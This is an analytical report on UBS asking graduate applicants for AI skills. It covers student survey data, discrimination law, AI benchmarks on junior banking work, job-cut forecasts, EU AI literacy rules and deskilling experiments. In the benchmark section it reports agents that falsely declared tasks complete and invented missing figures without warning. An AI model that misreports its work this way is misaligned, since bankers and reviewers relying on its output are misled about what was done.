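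These studies count against self-ratings more than against UBS's approach, because UBS asks applicants for evidence, such as a description of a particular table of figures, rather than a score out of five. But an interview answer still depends on what the applicant chooses to report, and interviews reward people who explain things well. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) compared a general test of AI knowledge with multiple-choice questions about realistic work scenarios. The scenario questions sometimes better predicted how people did on practical tasks, but the general test was the better predictor when the task was to explain their choices in their own words. If that holds more widely, an interview may favour candidates who know a lot about AI over those who are good at working with it.

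A short practical task would avoid some of this. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) screened participants for AI competence by having each person write an instruction for an AI assistant in a fictional scenario, rather than relying on self-ratings. A panel of AI models scored the instructions out of four, and their scores agreed well with those of human judges (a correlation of 0.83). UBS could go further and watch a candidate build and check a small table with AI. That would take more staff time than an interview question, and the bank would have to make an exception to its ban on AI in assessments.

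### When almost every student uses AI

Stephenson and Armstrong surveyed 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank. They found that 95 per cent used AI in some way, up from 66 per cent two years earlier, and 94 per cent had used it to help with assessed work.

When AI use is that common, asking applicants whether they use it is almost pointless. If 1,000 typical students applied, 950 could truthfully say yes. Those 950 would include people who copy whatever the chatbot produces, and the question might rule out some excellent candidates among the other 50. FStech reported that UBS asks how applicants have used AI, which makes more sense.

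Students vary much more in what they do with AI. In the survey, 61 per cent had used it to explain concepts when preparing assessed work, and about half had used it to summarise an article. Twelve per cent had put AI-generated text straight into their work, up from 3 per cent two years before. Pasting in text without editing it is close to the opposite of what UBS means by responsible use, though an interviewer might count these students as experienced users.

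The survey shows how often students use AI for different purposes, but not how well they use it. One student said AI had freed up time for critical analysis, and another wrote, "I'm not using my brain at all." Both would pass a test that only asked whether they used AI. UBS therefore has to distinguish between candidates almost entirely by the quality of the example they give, so it is a problem that nobody outside the bank knows how it judges quality.

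Many students will also have had little help learning what a good example looks like. While 68 per cent thought AI skills were essential today, only 48 per cent said their teachers were helping them develop these skills for their careers.

### Who may be at a disadvantage

Nearly all students use AI, but what they use it for varies with family background. Stephenson and Armstrong compared students from households where the main earner has a managerial or professional job with those where the main earner does manual work or is unemployed. In the first group, 59 per cent used AI to generate text, against 51 per cent in the second. The gap was proportionally larger for writing computer code and analysing data, which are closer to a junior banker's work than drafting an essay is. About 20 per cent of the first group used AI for each of these tasks, against about 13 per cent of the second.

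Men were also 12 percentage points more likely than women to have used AI at school, although the gap had narrowed slightly since the previous year. Men still used it more often, but the survey does not show that they used it better.

The university a student attends also matters, though less clearly. At the Russell Group, 24 research-intensive universities from which banks traditionally recruit, 39 per cent of students felt their university encouraged them to use AI, compared with 30 per cent at other universities founded before 1992. Arts and humanities students were less likely than others to feel their lecturers were helping them with AI skills. UBS says applicants don't need a degree in finance, so it presumably wants some of these students to apply.

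The evidence is mixed on whether the cost of AI tools explains the gap between richer and poorer students. About 17 per cent of students said the cost made them less likely to use the tools. Only 38 per cent said their university provided any, up from 9 per cent in 2024. Stephenson and Armstrong could not explain the gap, and pointed out that ChatGPT has a free version. Habits at school, or having a parent who uses AI in an office, could matter as much as the price of a subscription.

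UBS's reasoning tests may put some groups at a greater disadvantage than a well-run interview question about AI would. In American research, the average gap between Black and white candidates was 0.79 standard deviations on tests of general mental ability, but only 0.23 in structured interviews. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. These figures may not apply in Britain or Switzerland. The same research found a gap of 0.67 for work sample tests, which is a reason for caution about replacing the interview question with a practical task.

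In Britain and the EU, an employer commits indirect discrimination if it applies a neutral criterion that disadvantages a protected group without good reason. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an applicant must show that the criterion puts people who share a characteristic such as sex, race, age or disability at a particular disadvantage, and that it disadvantages the applicant personally. The criterion is still lawful if the employer can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU directives use a very similar test, in which the means must be appropriate and necessary. Neither the Act nor the directives list family income or choice of university as protected characteristics. A woman could therefore claim indirect sex discrimination over the AI criterion, but a student from a poor family could not bring a claim based on poverty. The gap in AI use at school would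 probably not be enough to win the woman's case. She would need evidence that women do worse on UBS's criterion, which only UBS is likely to have.

An employer would reply that it is reasonable to ask for AI skills because the job involves AI, and that anyone can learn them with free tools. The second point is fairly strong, since a student could do the packaging exercise with public annual reports and a free chatbot, though perhaps over several days because free versions often limit file uploads. But free tools do not help a student whose part-time job leaves no spare time, or one who has never heard what banks count as a good example.

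UBS's promise to train new recruits in AI from day one weakens the first point. If the bank can teach the skill after hiring, a tribunal might ask why applicants need it beforehand. UBS could answer that it only expects a basis to build on, and that an applicant who has never checked a chatbot's work would start too far behind. This answer would be easier to accept if applicants knew what the basis was. UBS already points them to practice versions of its online tests, and it could publish a sample AI question there with a good and a bad answer.

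## Why a bank wants junior staff who can use AI

Junior bankers at UBS spend much of their time building spreadsheets, researching companies and making slides, and AI can now do a first draft of all this work in minutes. The drafts still contain errors that no bank could show a client. UBS therefore has good reason to want juniors who can get a useful draft from a model and find its errors. Students who are good with AI may not be better at this, because finding the errors depends heavily on knowing banking.

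### What AI can do of a junior banker's work

The tasks in UBS's adverts are fairly standard for the industry. Interns in Global Banking build models for mergers and analyse industries for pitches, the presentations a bank gives to win a client's business. UBS offered its 2026 graduates in London work on valuation exercises and marketing materials. In an older advert on the job site iAgora, it wanted interns in its lending unit to prepare pitch books, the slide decks for these pitches. Global Markets interns at UBS extract "market moving data" and tell clients about recent trends.

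Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tested AI on much the same work in *BankerToolBench*. Most of the team works at Handshake AI, which supplies AI developers with experts to train and test their models. They worked with 502 current and former investment bankers, including some from UBS, to turn past assignments into 100 tasks. The tasks took bankers five hours on average, and the longest took 21. The AI worked as an agent, which means it opened files, looked up data and ran code to carry out the whole task without a person. A separate AI system graded each result against about 150 pass-or-fail criteria from the bankers and agreed with human graders 88 per cent of the time.

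The hardest of the common tasks was the merger model, which predicts how a takeover will change the buyer's profit per share. In a made-up case, a buyer earns 100 million a year and has 100 million shares, so it earns 1.00 per share. It issues 25 million new shares to buy a company that earns 20 million a year. Together they earn 120 million on 125 million shares, or 0.96 per share, a fall of 4 per cent. If the merged company also saves 10 million a year after tax, it earns 1.04 per share, a rise of 4 per cent. Whether the deal looks good or bad therefore depends on the savings, which are a guess.

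An agent can build this spreadsheet, but it can easily mishandle the savings. One running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 added $75 million of cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from costs. Profit might still come out right, but revenue would be too high, and so would any valuation based on it. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, entered most key values as fixed numbers where a banker would use formulas. Such a spreadsheet looks finished, but if the client asks what happens at a higher price, changing the price doesn't change the result. A person has to trace each assumption to its source, then change one and check whether the rest of the spreadsheet updates.

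AI can collect figures from company filings and write them up for an industry analysis, and the main danger is missing data. When an American regulator's database didn't return a filing, one agent sent the same request more than ten times. It ignored an error message that suggested another way to find the document, then declared the task complete. In other cases the agent made up the missing figures without warning. Invented data accounted for 13 per cent of the failures that Lau and colleagues classified for GPT-5.4, and faulty code or formulas for 41 per cent.

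A figure invented by AI looks like any other, so somebody has to check the figures against the filings. Newer software makes this quicker. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) presents a product for bankers that links each figure to the table or passage it came from. The link shows that the figure is in the source, but the banker still has to notice if a half-year profit is in a column of full-year profits.

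The nine AI models that Lau and colleagues tested scored 45 per cent on average for both pitch books and financial models, and 51 per cent for client and marketing materials as a whole. One slide deck gave a company's revenue as both 189.5 billion and 201 billion dollars, and another used Netflix's red instead of the bank's blue. OpenAI's product lets a bank load its own templates, which should prevent the colour errors. A person still has to compare every figure that appears twice and judge whether the proposal makes sense for the client.

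The closest test to the market data task comes from Vals AI, a company that compares AI models. Its benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, covers research by financial analysts. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead on 19 November 2026, with 69 per cent accuracy, at three and a half minutes and a cost of $4.83 per test. Meta's Muse Ember scored 64 per cent for six cents. Price is therefore hardly an obstacle, but accuracy is, because a salesperson on a trading floor may pass an answer to a client within minutes. Whoever sends it has to check that the figure is current and belongs to the right security.

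UBS also lets interns work on live deals, and the benchmarks provide little evidence about that work. Lau and colleagues left out confidential information, and their agents had no coworkers to ask and no clients who changed their minds halfway through. In its brochure for British applicants, UBS says some of this work, the execution of share and bond issues, is also "becoming more automated".

### How good the drafts are

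Bankers who rated the AI's work for Lau and colleagues judged none of it fit to send to a senior colleague unedited. GPT-5.4 did best, with about 16 per cent of its work acceptable after light edits. Only 13 per cent of tasks reached that standard in all three attempts. Still, more than half of the bankers would have used the output as a starting point, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*.

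The bankers' answer makes sense given that the agents took between 12 and 30 minutes per task, depending on the model and the software around it. OpenAI's *Model ML* describes another test, in which models built a spreadsheet workbook in roughly 4 to 12 minutes. If a task takes a banker five hours by hand, a draft that arrives in half an hour and needs two hours of checking and repair cuts the time in half. But a draft with an error in its basic structure may save no time, and the banker often won't know whether a draft has such an error until well into the checking.

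Lau and colleagues' results date from April 2026, when GPT-5.4 failed nearly half of the criteria. Models have improved a lot since then. LLM Stats' *BankerToolBench* lists a score of 76 per cent for M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax. In September, Mercor, which sells evaluations of AI by human experts, found high scores on its own tests, reported in *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* and *Best AI models for investment banking analysts*.

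| Test | Date in 2026 | Tasks | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankerToolBench (Lau and colleagues) | April | 100 junior banker tasks | GPT-5.4: 16 per cent of work acceptable after light edits |
| APEX-Agents (Mercor) | September | 160 analyst tasks for agents | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 71.3 per cent of tasks fully correct at the first attempt |
| APEX (Mercor) | September | 100 analyst tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash: average score of 73.2 per cent |
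| Finance Agent (Vals AI) | November | Financial research | Claude Fable 5.2: 69.5 per cent accuracy |

Part of the difference between 16 and 71.3 per cent comes from Mercor's tasks being smaller, rather than from progress. In one of them, the agent gets a finished merger model and has to edit it to produce eight new figures, all of which must be right. In BankerToolBench, the agent often has to deliver several files, and some tasks require a complete model. Lau and colleagues compared the two tests and found that the banking tasks in APEX-Agents took people about 1.4 hours on average, and that only 17 per cent required the agent to produce a file.

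Even so, an agent that gets seven in ten small tasks completely right would be very useful to a junior banker, as long as the banker can identify the other three. Mercor concluded that AI's financial models need expert review before they reach a deal team. Mercor and Handshake AI both earn money from human experts, so they have a financial interest in that conclusion, but Epoch AI, a research group without this business that studies trends in AI, found something similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at Epoch. None of them, including the two newest and strongest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

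### Whether the user's skill makes a difference

Testing applicants' AI skills only makes sense if some people get more out of the same model than others. None of the tests in the table can show this, because the models worked alone. A direct test would be to give the same task and model to two groups of new graduates, one that gave strong answers about AI at interview and one that gave weak answers, and compare their work.

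The closest evidence is another experiment by Lau and colleagues, who asked bankers to add two kinds of information to their instructions. One was banking knowledge that an experienced colleague would take for granted, such as definitions, conventions and ways of reasoning. The other was guidance on layout and labelling. Both raised the models' scores significantly. The researchers suggested that the models of the time might already be somewhat useful to bankers willing to write far more detailed requests than they would send to a colleague.

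So the instructions matter, which supports UBS's requirement. But the people who wrote them had at least two years' experience in investment banking, and much of what they added was knowledge of banking. For example, one of the agents' mistakes was to value a loss-making company by its price-to-earnings ratio, which a bank never does. A student who has spent three years using ChatGPT for essays can probably write a clear request, but doesn't know to rule out that method. This evidence supports teaching juniors about banking at least as much as selecting them for AI skills.

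Writing good instructions may also become less important. A bank can write down its conventions once and load them into the software with its templates, so that every new graduate benefits. OpenAI already sells a product that does this with templates. As tools improve in this way, the user's contribution shifts towards checking the output.

A better argument for the AI criterion is that using AI can teach people to check its work. Students who have caught a chatbot inventing a source know that fluent text can be false, and they are probably more careful with a merger model too. But experience with AI doesn't guarantee this. If AI makes junior bankers as overconfident as the medical students in Stephenson and Armstrong's report, UBS should care much more about whether an applicant has found and corrected mistakes than about how often they use AI.

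If a junior doesn't check their work and submits a model with typed-in numbers, a senior banker has to send it back or repair it, and the senior banker's time costs the bank more. AI lets a weak junior produce far more such work in a day, so one careless trainee could use up much of the time that AI saves the rest of the team. This is a plausible reason to ask about responsible use before hiring anyone.

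### UBS's own AI systems

UBS has been adding AI tools quickly. It launched more than 300 AI use cases in 2025, according to Banking Dive. Its first chief AI officer, Daniele Magazzeni, joined from JPMorgan Chase at the start of 2026. On 24 June 2026, chief executive Sergio Ermotti told a conference that the bank had about 500 AI applications and was about to introduce another 700 (trend.at, *UBS setzt auf KI und sieht Jobs dadurch schwinden*, 2026). By October, UBS counted 608 live use cases, 81 per cent more than a year earlier, and more than 1,090 in development.

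If Ermotti's "applications" and the later "use cases" are the same thing, UBS added about 100 in roughly four months. At that pace, UBS would need more than two years to deliver the 700 he promised. The number in development seems to be growing faster than the number in use, which is common when a company has many ideas and each must pass security and risk checks.

The total is also a poor measure of how much work AI does at UBS, because one use case could be an assistant that tens of thousands of people open every day and another a tool for a single team. UBS's aim of giving every employee AI-powered tools matters more to applicants. Ermotti described AI as a help to client advisers, portfolio managers, traders and sales staff, so a new graduate in almost any front-office team should expect to use it.

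The best-documented example comes from research, where UBS makes videos with avatars of its analysts. Swissinfo's *UBS deploys AI analyst clones* explains the process, which the bank introduced in January 2025:

1. The analyst goes to a studio, where the software company Synthesia records their face and voice.
2. The analyst writes a research report as usual.
3. A language model reads the report and drafts a script, which the analyst reviews.
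4. Synthesia's software turns the script into a video of the avatar.
5. The analyst approves the video before clients see it, with a label stating that AI created the content.

UBS published about 50,000 research documents a year but only about 1,000 videos, because its studio had no room for more. It hoped to make 5,000 videos a year using AI-generated avatars of its analysts. Taking part was voluntary, and by May 2025 more than 36 of UBS's 720 analysts, or about 5 per cent, had signed up (Prakash, *European bank UBS is seeing strong demand for AI-generated video avatars*). That is an early figure, and the number of analysts with an avatar may be much higher now. UBS had to slow the introduction for some people because the software flattened their accents.

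The avatars illustrate what UBS might mean by "outcomes and efficiency". Clients get more videos, and analysts spend less time in the studio. A spokesperson told Prakash that one analyst published a video while travelling to meet clients, after checking the script on the road. The analyst, who wrote the original report, can catch a mistake in the script or later in the video, and both checks depend on knowing the report well. Checking is harder for a junior banker who asks a model for an industry analysis, because there is no original to compare it with.

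How much all this saves is uncertain. Around the end of 2025, Jason Napier, UBS's head of research on European banks, said that "banks aren't delivering improved efficiency yet" (The Irish Times, *AI is forecast to ‘put 200,000 European banking jobs at risk’*, 2026). He attributed this to banks not yet using the tools fully, and urged doubters to spend more time with them. If he is right, hiring people who already know how to work with AI is one way to speed up adoption.

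### Fewer junior jobs

AI that does junior work might also reduce the number of juniors a bank needs. The forecast that news reports most often linked to UBS's requirement comes from the American bank Morgan Stanley. Its analysts estimated that 35 European banks with 2.12 million employees could use AI and branch closures to cut a tenth of those jobs, or about 212,000, by 2030. Most of the cuts would be in central services, such as administration, risk management and compliance. The Irish Times' account includes no separate estimate for junior investment bankers.

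In May 2026, Morgan Stanley changed its estimate of job losses. The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its forecast* put the new figure at up to 20 per cent, or roughly 400,000 jobs. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, gave a range of 10 to 20 per cent over five years, with many of the losses coming through retirement and other voluntary departures. The old forecast was 10 per cent, so only the upper end of that range is double.

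Both forecasts start from an efficiency gain of about 30 per cent. The first used a figure that "many banks have quoted", so it came from companies that want investors to believe in their savings. Morgan Stanley assumed that banks would turn between a third and two-thirds of the gain into job cuts. The Next Web pointed out that no one has yet shown this happening on a large scale.

UBS's shrinking workforce is poor evidence of AI's effect, because the bank would have made the cuts anyway. It has been removing jobs that it and Credit Suisse both had, and it planned to do so before most of its AI tools existed. FStech's *Morgan Stanley says 200,000 European banking jobs 'under threat' from AI* gave UBS's target as 85,000 employees by the end of the merger. In September 2026, UBS was still more than 12,000 above that, and AI may help it reach the target.

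The evidence about junior bankers is thinner and comes largely from people in the industry. *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (Short, 2026) quotes Debasish Patnaik, a senior partner who leads McKinsey's AI consulting business. He said banks were cutting classes of junior analysts by as much as two-thirds, while finding about 62 per cent of their AI talent in those same classes. Two-thirds is the most extreme case, so the typical cut could be far smaller.

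A cut of two-thirds is also more than the usual efficiency figures would justify. If AI saved 30 per cent of the time on every task, seven people could do the work of ten, but a cut of two-thirds would leave only three or four. Either AI saves junior bankers much more time than banks have told investors, or the banks with the deepest cuts had other reasons for them.

Some banks are cutting back, but Bank of America stuck to its plan to hire 2,000 summer interns and 2,000 full-time recruits in June 2026. It also wanted to keep its total headcount flat, so new graduates there are replacing people who leave, which still creates openings for students.

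There are other explanations for smaller classes. Timothy Lee, who runs the business and finance society at Warwick University, told Short that classes had grown fast before the pandemic because banks were doing well, and that banks no longer needed so many people. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, suspects that many companies use AI "to cover up" the fact that they had hired too many people. He had also said that the technology "will eliminate jobs", so he is not simply an AI sceptic. Companies' own explanations are unreliable because investors tend to prefer hearing about new technology to hearing about past mistakes.

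Payroll records would be a better test than announcements. If AI is the cause, employment should fall for young people in jobs that AI can do, such as financial analysis, but not for their older colleagues at the same bank or for young people in jobs that AI can't do. Even that pattern wouldn't be conclusive, because banks that want to save money usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and a hiring freeze affects the youngest most, with or without AI. The comparison with young people in other jobs helps only if those jobs depend on the economy in a similar way, and deal-making rises and falls with the economy much more than nursing does.

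### Which explanations fit

Productivity is the explanation with the most support, and the only one UBS has clearly given. The AI criterion is about better outcomes and efficiency. According to Wallstreetcn, UBS also said in its statement that it keeps reviewing its hiring criteria to reflect the skills it needs, and that AI is fundamentally reshaping financial services. The benchmarks suggest that AI can speed up this work if somebody competent checks the result, but they don't show that the AI criterion selects the people who will check it best.

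In June, Ermotti also argued that UBS had to engage with AI because its rivals would. This explains why a bank might act before it has good evidence. UBS would waste a few minutes of each interview if the criterion turned out to be useless, but ignoring AI skills that turned out to matter could leave it with a weaker group of juniors for years.

UBS may also see AI use as a sign that someone adapts well. The bank hasn't said so, but that would explain the word "experimental" in its AI criterion. IMD, a Swiss business school, describes AI Kettle, a programme UBS started in 2024 in which staff could try out AI in a protected environment and compete with each other. Given that programme, UBS presumably likes applicants who experiment on their own.

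AI models change so quickly that adaptability is more valuable than skill with any particular one. On Mercor's test for agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 11.9 per cent of the tasks, and its successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, completed 71.3 per cent. Someone who tried the older model and reasonably gave up would soon have had a badly outdated view of what AI could do. Successful applicants for 2027 will work with models that didn't exist when they applied. An interview answer about AI may not be a good measure of adaptability, however, since someone who learned a language or changed degree course may have shown just as much.

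The remaining explanation is that UBS plans to hire fewer juniors and expects each of them to do more. Ermotti came close to saying this when he said that some jobs in finance would probably disappear, or that banks would need fewer people for the same work. But he was talking about the whole sector, and UBS has not connected the AI criterion with a smaller intake. The best evidence for this explanation would be if UBS's graduate and intern classes shrank over the next few years while its number of deals stayed the same.

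## Training after hiring and the risk to basic skills

UBS trains its graduates in AI after hiring them, and at least one of its programmes makes the training compulsory. A course in using AI doesn't remove the more serious risk that juniors who leave routine work to a model will never learn enough banking to notice its mistakes. Experiments show that AI can reduce learning in this way, and that the effect depends heavily on how people use it, but they tested programmers and school pupils rather than junior bankers.

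### The AI Fluency Pathway

UBS has published very little about the AI Fluency Pathway beyond the three topics that KIberblick quoted: real use cases, responsible application and sound judgment. It has not said how long the course lasts, who teaches it or whether it ends with a test.

KIberblick found the description on UBS's page for the Graduate Talent Program on 8 September. A copy of the page from 30 August doesn't mention the Pathway. The bank may have added it between those dates, or the copy may be incomplete. The copy describes a two-day induction and "Ready 4 Work" training, which prepares graduates for their specific jobs. Each graduate also has a line manager and a "buddy" throughout the programme.

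The best evidence that the training is compulsory is the Zurich wealth management advert. To finish the 18-month programme, graduates must "successfully complete the internal AI fluency training", work in at least one other division and take a course in wealth management. UBS applies these conditions to its wealth management graduates across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The advert does not call the training "Pathway", but it is almost certainly the same course. The word "successfully" suggests that attendance alone is not enough, though UBS does not explain what happens to a graduate who fails.

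This team does not ask applicants for AI skills. The investment bank does, but it is less clear who there has to take the course. In an article about both graduates and interns, TNW wrote that successful candidates go through the Pathway. But UBS describes the Pathway as part of the graduate programme, so an intern who stays for ten weeks may never take it.

More is known about AI-venture, a team challenge for graduates in 11 locations. In UBS's *Navigating the AI expedition*, a British graduate describes getting a real UBS dataset, choosing models to analyse it and presenting the results to senior managers. A graduate in Qatar helped build a system that finds errors in data passing from the front office, which deals with clients, to the back office, which processes their transactions. Her team wrote it with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. This experience is useful but closer to software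 engineering than to checking a merger model.

The AI Champions Network is for enthusiasts. An analyst in asset management told UBS that she joined after being nominated, received training and later did a rotation on the bank's AI Transformation team. The network has just over 500 members, about half a per cent of UBS's workforce, so most trainees will only hear about it through a colleague.

### Selecting for a skill and teaching it

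Whether UBS needs to select new employees for AI skills as well as train them depends on how much the training narrows the differences in skill between people.

Suppose one recruit finds eight of ten errors planted in an AI-written financial model, and another finds four. If the Pathway brings both up to nine, UBS gained almost nothing by preferring the first recruit. If it helps each find one more, the first is still far ahead and the selection was worthwhile. UBS has not published anything that would show which outcome is more realistic.

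There are sensible reasons to assess AI skills at hiring and also teach them afterwards. Applicants can't know which AI tools UBS has approved, which client data they may enter or who has to sign off the result, so the bank must teach this. The habit of doubting a plausible answer may take longer to form than a course lasts, so there is reason to look for it at the interview. The AI criterion and the Pathway may therefore cover different parts of AI fluency, but this is a guess about UBS's reasoning.

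Some banks started with training. According to the CFA Institute's *How AI is changing entry-level jobs and training in the investment industry* (2025), JPMorgan has required generative AI training for every new employee since 2024. In September 2025, Citi began teaching most of its workforce to write prompts, the instructions people give a model.

### What EU law requires

UBS also has a legal reason to train its staff. Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks. The article's original wording, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required companies to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

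The EU has weakened companies' duty to promote AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but not to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The EU reasoned that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

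The duty is now mainly about effort, so a bank that gives its staff suitable training probably complies even if one trainee still can't recognise an invented figure. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator, explains that companies need no certificates, standardised courses or AI officer. The duty applies to companies of any size or sector, even those that only use a chatbot. The regulator still recommends keeping records of training, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if it leads to harm.

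Switzerland is outside the EU, but the Act applies to much of what UBS does. It covers organisations in the EU that use AI, and organisations elsewhere if people in the EU use the output. UBS has a large technology workforce in Krakow and Wroclaw, so the duty clearly applies in Poland. It could also apply in Zurich, where the wealth management team serves families from the Nordic countries and a graduate might send a client in Stockholm an AI-generated summary.

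UBS builds some AI systems itself, which can make it a "provider" as well as a user. The amended text of the Act, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), covers providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever those providers are based. Because the Act can apply in so many ways, training everyone to the same standard is easier than working out which employees it covers.

However, the Act covers people who already work for or on behalf of a company and sets no rules on whom to hire, so it does not explain the AI criterion. It also does not require anyone to pass a course, so the condition in the Zurich advert goes further than the law.

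### How juniors learn to find mistakes

The worry about basic skills starts from how bankers have traditionally learned. For example, a junior might have to compare a company's value with its operating profit of 100 million. Its shares are worth 900 million, and it has debts of 300 million and no cash. A buyer of the whole business would also take on the debts, so the company's value is 1,200 million, or twelve times its operating profit.

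1. The junior forgets the debt and calculates nine times profit.
2. A senior banker thinks nine looks low for this industry and sends the work back.
3. The junior goes through the calculation, finds the missing debt and learns why it belongs there.
4. After several mistakes like this, the junior also begins to notice when a figure looks too low.

If a model does the calculation correctly, the junior gets no practice in any of the four steps. If the model leaves out the debt, the junior has to notice the error without having learned what to look for. The senior banker may still catch it, but the junior can easily pass the correction on to the model without understanding it. The damage would show years later, when the junior is a senior banker and has to check others' work.

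Conor Hillery, JPMorgan's co-head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, warned in December 2025 that banks must take care that people "don't lose an understanding of the basics and fundamentals", as quoted by Abdullahi (2026) in *Morgan Stanley Warns AI Could Eliminate 200,000 Banking Jobs in Europe*. Otherwise, he said, "we're storing up a big problem for the future". He was speaking at the Financial Times' Global Banking Summit, according to Wallstreetcn.

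Hillery was not arguing against AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Is Your Banking Job Safe?*, JPMorgan wants to speed up routine tasks while making sure juniors still learn to build cash-flow models and analyse price-to-earnings ratios. Hillery has seen many juniors learn the job, so his opinion deserves some weight, but he gave no figures showing that their skills were getting worse.

The worry is easy to overstate, because not all routine work teaches judgement. A junior who spends an evening moving logos around a slide learns very little about companies, so handing that work to a model would do no harm. The risk is greatest in tasks where juniors can learn from their mistakes how a business or a deal works.

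TNW goes further, suggesting that UBS's interviews might favour the wrong people, because someone who has used AI for everything since school will have plenty of examples to offer but may have the weakest basic skills. This is possible, but UBS also requires a good degree and bans AI from its reasoning tests, which should exclude some of these applicants. However, the tests would not measure whether someone can learn valuation without help.

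### The "never-skilling" study

TNW supports its argument with a "July study" that described the effect as "never-skilling". The description closely matches *Never-skilling*, an article on TNW's own site, but neither of the two publications that article covers is from July. They are a January 2026 experiment with programmers and a May article in the journal *Nature Medicine*.

Never-skilling means that a beginner never becomes competent, whereas deskilling means that an expert gets worse through lack of practice. The Nature Medicine article used "never-skilling" to describe medical trainees who rely on AI during their early clinical years. It also warned of "mis-skilling", in which a trainee accepts an AI error and remembers it as fact. For example, a junior banker might wrongly learn from an AI model that debt doesn't matter when valuing a company.

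The Nature Medicine article, led by a team at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, is a Perspective, which makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment. It acknowledges that there was no direct evidence from medical training. TNW's statement that juniors who lean on AI "often fail" to develop an instinct for debugging therefore rests mainly on the experiment with programmers, which tested them only once.

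### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that tested whether they understood the ideas behind Trio and could read and find errors in code that used it.

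The group with AI did clearly worse. Anthropic, where the research took place, reports average scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17 but still large. If AI had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred experiments.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably made them better at finding errors afterwards. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, but the only people who ran out of time on the second task were four who worked without AI.

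Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then left all the code to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
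| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged 33 per cent. The table can't show that asking questions would have helped the others, because the groups are small and people chose how to work. Those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested or more able.

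The people who kept asking AI to fix or check their work scored lowest. UBS wants responsible use, and a trainee could easily think that asking a model "is this right?" counts as checking their work. It may well catch some errors, but judging by these results, the trainee learns little from it.

### School pupils and consultants

The best evidence that the design of the tool matters comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. A second used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and was designed not to give away the answer. A third practised without AI.

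During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hints scored 127 per cent higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The hints largely removed this harm, but pupils who had used them did no better than those who had practised without AI.

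Good work done with AI is therefore weak evidence of learning, and a bank that judges trainees only by their finished spreadsheets could fail to notice that they lack basic skills.

Management consultants are more like bankers than school pupils are. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without a technical background who used AI for data science. The consultants could do more with AI, but lost the extra ability when they no longer had it. Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an "exoskeleton", a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it. The consultants hadn't necessarily become worse at anything, and if a bank's AI tools are always available, ability that depends on them may be good enough for some tasks. However, checking the tool itself requires some ability that doesn't come from the tool.

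### How far the results apply to banks

The programming experiment resembles a junior banker's situation. The formulas in a merger model depend on each other, much like lines of code, and finding the faulty one takes similar reasoning. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as they could, which is how juniors work when a pitch is due the next morning.

InfoQ (2026) quotes a critic who objected that the experiment showed only how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. That objection is fair for experienced staff, but new graduates learn something new almost every day, so the experiment may be a better guide to them than to the programmers who took part. Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

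The biggest difference is time. The programmers had 35 minutes with Trio and took the quiz straight afterwards, while a UBS graduate has 18 months or more, with many chances to repeat a task. A poor start might not matter by the tenth valuation, or taking the same shortcut might weaken the graduate's skills a little more each time. The programmers also had no senior colleague to question their work.

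Banks are also moving towards agents, while the experiment used a chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more. Writing a question for a chatbot at least makes people think about the problem, and some participants spent several minutes on a single question. This prediction is a reason to take the result seriously, but the experiment did not test it.

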